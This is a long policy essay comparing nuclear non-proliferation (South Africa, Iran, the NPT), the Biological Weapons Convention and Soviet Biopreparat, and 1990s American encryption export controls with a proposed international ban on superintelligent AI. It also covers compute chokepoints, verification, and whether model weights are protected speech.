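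President F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after taking office in 1989. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in Angola had faded, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. Critics suspect that it also didn't want a future black-majority government to inherit the bomb. South Africa dismantled its bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed in 1993 that they had existed. IAEA inspectors then checked years of production records against the remaining uranium.

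South Africa's case comes closest to supporting the idea that only political upheaval can hold back a powerful technology, because the weapons disappeared as the old political order was ending. But the old government dismantled the bombs about three years before the 1994 election brought Nelson Mandela to power. The transition was a huge change but not a political rupture, since it went through negotiations and the sitting parliament.

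### Iran: from a negotiated limit to bombing

An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It also accepted the Additional Protocol and extra monitoring of its centrifuge production. In exchange, the other countries lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

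The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the main limits, and the other parties wanted to keep the deal, but President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. He needed no vote in Congress because the deal was not a ratified treaty, so one American election was enough to undo the restriction. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021.

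In June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the finding, and the United States joined in.

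The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. But Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which ended the inspections, and the agency lost track of the uranium. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done.

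The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the 2025 strikes, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

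Iran's ambassador argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) that his country cannot safely admit inspectors while under attack. He adds that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material and that it withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. The European Union replies in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors' return and that Iran cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Iran could at least send a written account of its uranium without admitting anyone. It may fear that the account would give its enemies a list of targets, and it has told the IAEA that it is worried about leaks.

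On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the council unlikely, since both countries have vetoes. The UN sanctions that lapsed under the 2015 deal had returned in 2025, but Russia and China don't recognise them. Eight days after the board's vote, they vetoed a new mandate for the experts who monitor those sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026), although 11 of the council's 15 members voted for it.

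### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock largely to one paragraph in the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran rejected it and wanted the statement to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites.

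The five nuclear-weapon states cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The lack of these commitments is the weakest part of the treaty's bargain. Countries that gave up the option of a bomb have waited more than half a century for those five to disarm, and inspectors check only whether the non-nuclear states are keeping their promise.

The failed conference changed no legal obligation, but its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The next conference will take place in 2031. Members can keep a treaty in force long after they stop agreeing on how to enforce it.

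### Three months' notice

Leaving the treaty is legally easy. Under Article X, a state may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and explain its reasons, but the other members have no power to block the withdrawal.

Only North Korea has used the treaty's withdrawal clause. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 members still includes North Korea.

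Iran could be the next country to leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported. A government can therefore leave by ordinary procedure. The main deterrent is how other countries might respond, but this deters a country less if it is already under sanctions and bombardment.

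The treaty's three-month notice period helps only if a state is more than three months from a bomb when it gives notice. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away, so other countries would have had time to respond. An AI treaty with the same clause would need a similar margin. If a country kept its chips and its best models, it could prepare during the notice period and start a training run the treaty had forbidden the day after it left.

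### Can AI chips play the part of uranium?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses uranium as its main example of a controlled technology. Private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, even though cheap energy would be useful. The companion also argues that better verification would allow more kinds of AI work to continue under a ban. The 2015 nuclear deal similarly let Iran keep some enrichment because it was closely monitored.

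Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, argues in *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?* that computing power is not as scarce or trackable as uranium ore. This is a poor comparison, because uranium ore is fairly common and enrichment is the scarce step. Leading chips also come from fewer suppliers than uranium does. Whether governments can track chips after they are sold is a separate problem.

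His other objections are stronger. A bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1970, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its compute threshold as methods improved. Each reduction would subject more companies and more ordinary computing to inspection.

A deeper problem is that models can be copied. The IAEA can account for nuclear material because whatever leaves one place must turn up in another. That also holds for chips, so inspectors could count them, but a thief can copy a finished model's weights and leave the original in place. Payne notes that someone could carry a superintelligence around on a hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run the copy, but probably far fewer than the developer needed to train the model.

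Payne points out that governments controlled both the means of making bombs and the experts, while a handful of technology companies dominate AI. This makes control easier in one respect, since a company has no army and a court can order it to admit inspectors. But companies can lobby against the rules, and they have far more to lose than a weapons laboratory did. The treaty could offer countries nuclear electricity in place of the bomb because reactor fuel is enriched much less than weapons material. With AI, however, the same chips serve customers and train new models, and the abilities that make a model valuable may also make it dangerous.

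Supporters of a ban can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that nobody has superintelligence yet. The nuclear treaty had to let five countries keep weapons it denied to everyone else, and this inequality still divides its members. A ban on superintelligence could apply equally to every country, and no government would have to give up a weapon it already relied on. The ban could also come early enough to enforce. The United States attacked Iraq and Iran when they had no bomb, but has not attacked North Korea since its 2006 nuclear test.

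Even if a ban on superintelligence applied the same rules to every country, one that took effect in late 2026 would preserve the American lead in frontier models, and China would have to accept that. It would also be harder to tell when a country was close to superintelligence than when it was close to a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can measure uranium enriched to 60 per cent and know roughly how much work remains to reach weapons-grade 90 per cent, but researchers have no agreed scale for how far an AI system is from superintelligence.

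## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention allows no country to keep the weapons it bans. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 parties and describes the convention as the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, violated it on an enormous scale for nearly two decades.

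### Why nobody inspects

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991, *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*). Under Article I of the 1972 convention, states promise never to make, keep or acquire germs or toxins unless both the kind and the amount suit a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it. They also give up munitions and equipment for spreading germs or toxins.

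Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Both uses require the same equipment, so an observer can't immediately tell medical research from a weapons programme. Some specialists increasingly believe this may make true verification impossible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

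The obstacle to inspection was simpler in 1972. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) recounts that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection of its weapons until the late 1980s. France at first refused to join the treaty because nobody could verify it. The United States accepted it anyway, having already renounced its own biological weapons unconditionally in November 1969. It was not giving up much, since American officials thought these weapons had little military value, but few governments think that about advanced AI.

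A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did. Since 1987 states have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories, but these are not legally binding. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) sorts the existing measures into legally binding, politically binding and voluntary layers, and calls verification an "elusive" fourth layer.

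### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that military commanders considered closing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

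In 1971 a secret Soviet decree ordered the development of modern biotechnology for military use and created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation but reported to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet government was already doing what the convention would forbid when it signed in April 1972.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants in the whole programme, which operated under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and civilian ministries. Their scientists turned smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons and altered some germs to make them deadlier or hardier. The government classified this work even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because those were legal.

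KGB officers told Soviet scientists in briefings that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials appear to have expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

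The lack of inspectors therefore made it harder for the United States to prove that it had stopped. Better proof might not have changed Soviet policy, though. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the United States had stopped, and that military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats to help generals get funding.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

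The leak gave outsiders their best physical evidence of a violation in the programme's first decade, but no international body had the right to visit the plant. The Soviet authorities moved the plant's production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. From 1984 the United States stated in its annual reports that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, but the programme continued. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference of the treaty's members that his country had no biological weapons and was not working to produce them.

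### What insiders revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network of nominally civilian laboratories that worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir about the programme. Leitenberg attributes the programme's exposure essentially to Pasechnik's defection, and gives much less credit to the arms treaties of the Gorbachev years or even to the end of the Soviet Union. Two more defectors, in 1992 and 1993, supplied much of the evidence that Russia had not fully stopped the programme.

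Detection through defectors was slow. Pasechnik reached Britain about 18 years after the decree that created Biopreparat, and the Soviet government could still deny what he said. Defectors' knowledge was also uneven. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from the civilian side of the programme, and even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the army meant to use the weapons. The officers who ran the military side have kept silent or denied that the programme was offensive.

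This kind of evidence is also biased, because a secret programme from which nobody defected would not appear in the record. The Soviet case shows that insiders can expose a programme that other methods miss, but not how often they do.

Some proposed AI treaties would protect whistleblowers, and the Soviet experience supports this. AI researchers at private companies can change jobs and talk to journalists far more easily than Soviet scientists could. But a government that wanted to break a ban could move the work into a military laboratory with a small, carefully chosen staff. It might also need only a year or two to finish a forbidden system, so a defector who came forward after 18 years would be too late.

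### Did the Soviet collapse end the violation?

The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and Russia admitted the violation a month later. Of the well-known cases, this comes closest to a political rupture ending a government's secret breach of a ban on a dangerous technology, but the sequence of events is more complicated than that.

After Pasechnik defected, President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Western visitors got into a Soviet facility in 1991, while he was still in power. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned the work by decree. In September Russia said in a joint statement with the United States and Britain that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military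 biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent, but in February Yeltsin had promised to cut that funding to zero.

The timing suggests that the Soviet collapse mattered a great deal to Russia's admission. Gorbachev had kept denying the violations for more than two years, and Yeltsin had less reason to protect the old government's secrets. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general Yeltsin chose to oversee the clean-up, said that Russia admitted the violations only after "the totalitarian regime collapsed". But Kuntsevich had been deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, so it suited him to blame the regime.

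Leitenberg gives more weight to foreign pressure. He writes that Russia halted at least part of the programme only after extensive pressure from the American and British governments. An American law also barred aid for dismantling Russia's strategic weapons unless the president certified that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements.

These explanations are compatible, since the threat to withhold aid worked partly because the collapse had left Russia short of money. Before the collapse, foreign pressure had produced only a visit and more denials. Without that pressure, the collapse might have left a poorer programme that nobody admitted to. The collapse probably explains why the admission came in 1992, and the defectors and foreign pressure explain why biological weapons were on Yeltsin's agenda.

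Neither fully dismantled the programme. Inspections in 1993 and 1994 found that a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" remained, and American officials said that Yeltsin's decrees had not reached the people doing the work. The Ministry of Defence kept its biological institutes running and closed to outsiders. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the American government declined in April 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with the convention.

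Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and Russia now officially says that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the convention allows. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" technology among the bases for future weapons. Zilinskas fears that Russia could revive the programme from stored germs and old recipes, but he concedes that outsiders can't know whether Russia's military institutes have developed new weapons since the early 1990s. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, finds "considerable uncertainty" about how much of the old capability Russia has dismantled. In 2021 the US State Department concluded that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

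The case therefore gives only partial support to the claim that binding limits require a political rupture. The new government imposed a restriction that the old one had secretly refused to follow, but it didn't enforce it on its own military, and a later leader took back the admission. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969 through an ordinary presidential decision.

The collapse also created new dangers. According to NTI, analysts worry about the security of Russia's germ collections and who might recruit the former weapons scientists. A state that collapsed while it had a powerful AI system could similarly lose control of the model's weights, and copies would be much easier to carry away than germs.

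### The inspection protocol

The exposure of the Soviet programme strengthened the case for inspections. Diplomats spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said that such "flawed diplomatic arrangements" would increase the danger of biological warfare.

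In September 2001 The New York Times reported on secret American research into germ defence that came close to the treaty's limits. Diplomatic sources told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. Defensive research is the hardest activity for inspectors to judge, because scientists may have to make a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it.

At a conference late that year, the United States proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which would have left the investigated country in control of the site. The European Union wanted investigators to be able to visit suspicious facilities too. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States offered annual meetings if members formally ended the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. The other delegations were dismayed, and the conference adjourned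 for almost a year. By September 2002 the United States opposed even the annual meetings it had suggested.

Talks on verification made little progress for the next two decades. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant".

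Little came of the proposal in the following months. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a specialist blog about biological and chemical weapons, notes that the White House published no plan. An American official explained the proposal to diplomats in Geneva that December, but he discussed verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it to AI. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the same month. The working group's draft report at that point proposed another working group to develop compliance and verification measures.

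At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over limits on exporting biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The final session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates hoped to agree on recommendations for a 2027 review conference. They were still discussing "a path towards" stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded them that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

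### Fermenters and data centres

The Soviet Union built most of its illegal facilities after the United States had destroyed its own stockpile. A government that secretly breaks a ban can gain more when its rivals comply, because it may become the only one with the technology. An AI treaty that relied on promises would have the same weakness, and public statements of support would be poor evidence that a country had stopped developing the banned AI.

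But it should be harder to hide a large AI training run than a biological weapons programme. A fermenter that grows anthrax can sit in an ordinary vaccine plant, whereas training a frontier model still takes a large data centre.

This advantage is smaller than it first appears. Many of Biopreparat's buildings were in plain sight, and the Soviet government hid what people did inside them. Likewise, satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need access to the site or to reliable records of what the chips were doing. The Soviet Union refused that kind of access in 1972, and the United States refused it in 2001. A secret training run would also leave no physical evidence comparable to the Sverdlovsk spores.

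The biological precedent is a closer match for the parts of AI development that need less hardware, such as small experiments, research into better methods and the use of stolen weights. If better methods eventually let developers train dangerous systems on a few hundred chips, an illegal AI laboratory could be as easy to hide as a biological weapons programme disguised as a vaccine plant.

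## American encryption controls: a restriction on software that was undone

Anyone with a computer can copy a program in seconds, which makes software harder to contain than a germ that someone has to grow and keep alive. For most of the 1990s, the United States nevertheless tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad. The controls restricted the country's largest software companies for years, until the administration that had defended the policy abandoned it. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) give a detailed account in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, though they openly side with the opponents of the controls.

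### Keys as munitions

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, governments had the advanced methods almost to themselves. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that uses a pair of linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it, so two people can communicate securely without ever having met. American intelligence officials worried that they would lose the ability to eavesdrop, and they tried to discourage research on encryption. (The National Security Agency, or NSA, made a similar attempt in late 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, The New York Times reported.)

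The State Department treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed its permission to export them. By 1994 it normally refused permission for software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial data. The rule restricted only the tools for encrypting and decrypting messages, so people could still send encrypted messages abroad.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker can try them all. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The government's own civilian standard, DES, used 56 bits, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many.

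In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how weak even 56 bits had become. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys per second, and found a DES key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. At the same speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
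| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Encryption limited to 40 bits therefore protected foreign customers from casual snoops but not from the NSA, which was the limit's purpose. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate, weaker versions of their products for export. Many smaller companies couldn't afford two versions and sold the weak one at home as well.

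The controls were binding on leading companies and were imposed by ordinary law, despite the industry's opposition. They were easy to enforce against these companies because the products were sold openly and any official could check the length of the keys.

### PGP gets out

Individuals were much harder to control. In 1991 the computer scientist Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted emails and files with strong keys. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The government regarded posting software on the internet as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him. Convicting him might have frightened other programmers, but the government could not have recalled the copies of PGP that people already had.

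The rules also drew an absurd distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk of its contents. The State Department allowed the book, which included pages of source code, but treated the disk as a munition. PGP's supporters later used this distinction to export the program's source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

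### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed instead to let the public have strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every key. Manufacturers would put the Clipper chip, which NSA engineers had helped design, into telephones. The Treasury would hold one half of each chip's key and a standards agency in the Commerce Department would hold the other, and both would release their halves to investigators with legal authority to listen.

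The chip's secret algorithm was strong. A panel of outside experts estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking it cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. The algorithm's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, offsetting those 24 doublings takes 36 years.

Most critics objected to the government holding the keys. Of the 320 comments the standards agency received, two were favourable. In February 1994 the government adopted the chip's technology as a voluntary federal standard anyway, and it planned to buy enough devices to shape the market. In a poll the next month, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could disable the government's access and still use the chip's strong encryption. The chip checked the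 data that investigators needed with only a 16-bit code, so a user could forge that data by trying about 65,536 random values.

The Clipper chip had failed by 1995, but officials kept the idea behind it in the export rules, offering to let companies export stronger products if they deposited the keys with approved third parties. This could work only if other countries demanded the same, because otherwise foreign customers could buy a product with no deposited key. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the scheme, and the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and growth and probably ineffective.

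### From munition to ordinary export

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a study of encryption policy. Its main recommendation was that Americans should stay free to make, sell and use any kind of encryption within the United States. The council also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, which weakened officials' appeals to secret evidence.

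That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Exporters still needed licences for most strong products, and the government still wanted access to keys. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key, the government let companies export 56-bit products without a licence or a key-recovery plan. It also relaxed the rules for stronger products used in banking and health care.

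Meanwhile, Representative Bob Goodlatte had introduced a bill to remove most of the export limits. It never became law, but 258 of the 435 House members eventually sponsored it. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on retail encryption products, regardless of key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000 and included an exemption for publicly available source code. The government still restricted exports to sanctioned countries and many sales to foreign governments and armies.

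Many browsers and websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force them to fall back on these keys, which by then took only hours to break.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both his paper and his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that courts almost never reviewed export decisions. A would-be exporter's main hope was therefore a constitutional challenge, and Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

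He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely tolerate. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the licensing scheme failed because it gave officials boundless discretion and guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor review by a court.

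The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling on 30 September 1999 and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, in Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but he never won a new precedent to replace the one he had lost.

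Two other appeals courts did issue lasting rulings. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government may regulate what the code does if it has a good enough reason. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

### What ended the controls

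Commercial pressure probably did the most to undo the controls. The government relaxed its rules for banks and other favoured industries before relaxing them for ordinary customers, which suggests it was responding to business demands. A think tank estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but this figure is very uncertain and was published during a lobbying campaign. The industry got a better argument in June 1999, when a university study found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with products that were on average about as good as American ones. Refusing an export licence therefore often gave the sale to a foreign competitor.

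Copying made the controls less useful, but it didn't defeat them by itself. Anyone abroad who badly wanted strong encryption could get PGP from 1991. But most people used whatever encryption came with their software, so the 40-bit limit kept helping American eavesdroppers for several more years.

The courts had a narrower effect. The White House announced its reversal four months after Bernstein won, and his lawsuit probably helps explain the exemption for public source code. But the ruling covered only source code. In their petition for a rehearing, government lawyers Ogden, Mueller and colleagues argued that the controls on other encryption products could stay in force without the controls on source code. So even if the government had lost its final appeal, the limits on finished products from Microsoft or Apple might have remained.

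The National Research Council made it more respectable for the government to loosen its controls, and the move to the Commerce Department took encryption out of a system built for weapons. Neither change removed the limits on strong keys, and dropping the Zimmermann case didn't change any rules.

The rules of January 2000 came less than nine years after the release of PGP. Vice President Al Gore championed the Clipper chip in 1993 and announced the relaxations of 1996 and 1998, so the restriction ended without a change of administration. A national-security justification was not enough to keep the restriction in place once the costs fell on a growing industry and foreigners could get the same product elsewhere.

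### How far this applies to AI

People can copy a model's weights as easily as PGP, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The main difference between encryption software and frontier AI is how they are made. Zimmermann could write PGP on a personal computer using published mathematics, and hundreds of foreign companies could write similar software. Frontier AI developers depend on scarce chips, so a government has a chance to act before there is anything to copy. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, so open-weight models weaken any control on hardware.

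A leak of superintelligence would also matter more than the spread of PGP did. The encryption controls were meant to keep most foreign communications readable, and they could still do that despite PGP because most people never installed it. A ban on superintelligence might fail completely if a single group obtained a copy and had the chips to run it.

The industry is less united than it was in the 1990s, when the big computer companies all wanted to sell strong encryption. Most leading American AI developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models, so limits on publishing weights could hurt their competitors more than them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. A cap on the most capable models would restrict the leading developers directly,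 and they would have far more money at stake than software companies did in 1999.

### Are model weights speech?

A law requiring a licence to publish model weights would face the same kind of challenge that Bernstein brought. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that such a law should usually survive. Programmers can read source code, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand without running the model or analysing it by computer. People distribute weights mainly so that machines can carry out a task. Some might call weights scientific data, which Rozenshtein accepts the Constitution may protect, but he thinks their main use is still to operate a machine.

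He allows two exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against regulation, the government would need an important reason for restricting them that was unrelated to suppressing the message. A limit on weights might also violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that its code is unreadable. He considers this a minor problem because most people use models through the cloud. But a ban on superintelligence would block cloud access too, so the second exception would matter much more.

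A recent decision supports his general approach. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns, and a company that published such files sued. The Third Circuit ruled against the company in February 2026. Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) holds that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The company had not given enough facts about its files to show that.

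The opinion concerned guns, and its test depends on how people use a particular file. A university that published a small model for others to study would have a better claim to protection than a company that released weights for customers to run. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, since the court confirmed that some code is protected. The gun-file company has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the justices told New Jersey's attorney general in September to respond.

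Other lawyers start from what models produce. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that the First Amendment also protects developers' choices about training data and guardrails. If courts agree, laws that dictate how a model must answer would be in more danger than a limit on training compute, which applies whatever the model says. The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech said that it was "not prepared" to decide, and the case settled, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

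The policy analyst Dean Ball wants to go further. In June 2026, the month the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, he called for test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5* and writes that First Amendment law "could get weird fast".

### A licence that could survive in court

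In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The flaws the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules suggest what those protections should be. Congress would set specific grounds for refusing a licence, such as a model's measured ability to help make biological weapons, so that officials couldn't refuse one because they disliked the developer or the viewpoints in its model's output. The agency would have to decide by a fixed deadline. If it refused, a court would quickly review the refusal, and the government would have to justify it. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

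The law would also be safer in court if it exempted research papers and ordinary source code. A court that considered weights partly speech might then still uphold the licence as a rule about what a model can do, as the Second Circuit upheld the ban on the DVD program. Licensing large training runs should be easier to defend than licensing publication, because operating a data centre looks much less like speech, though Ball's test cases would challenge that too.

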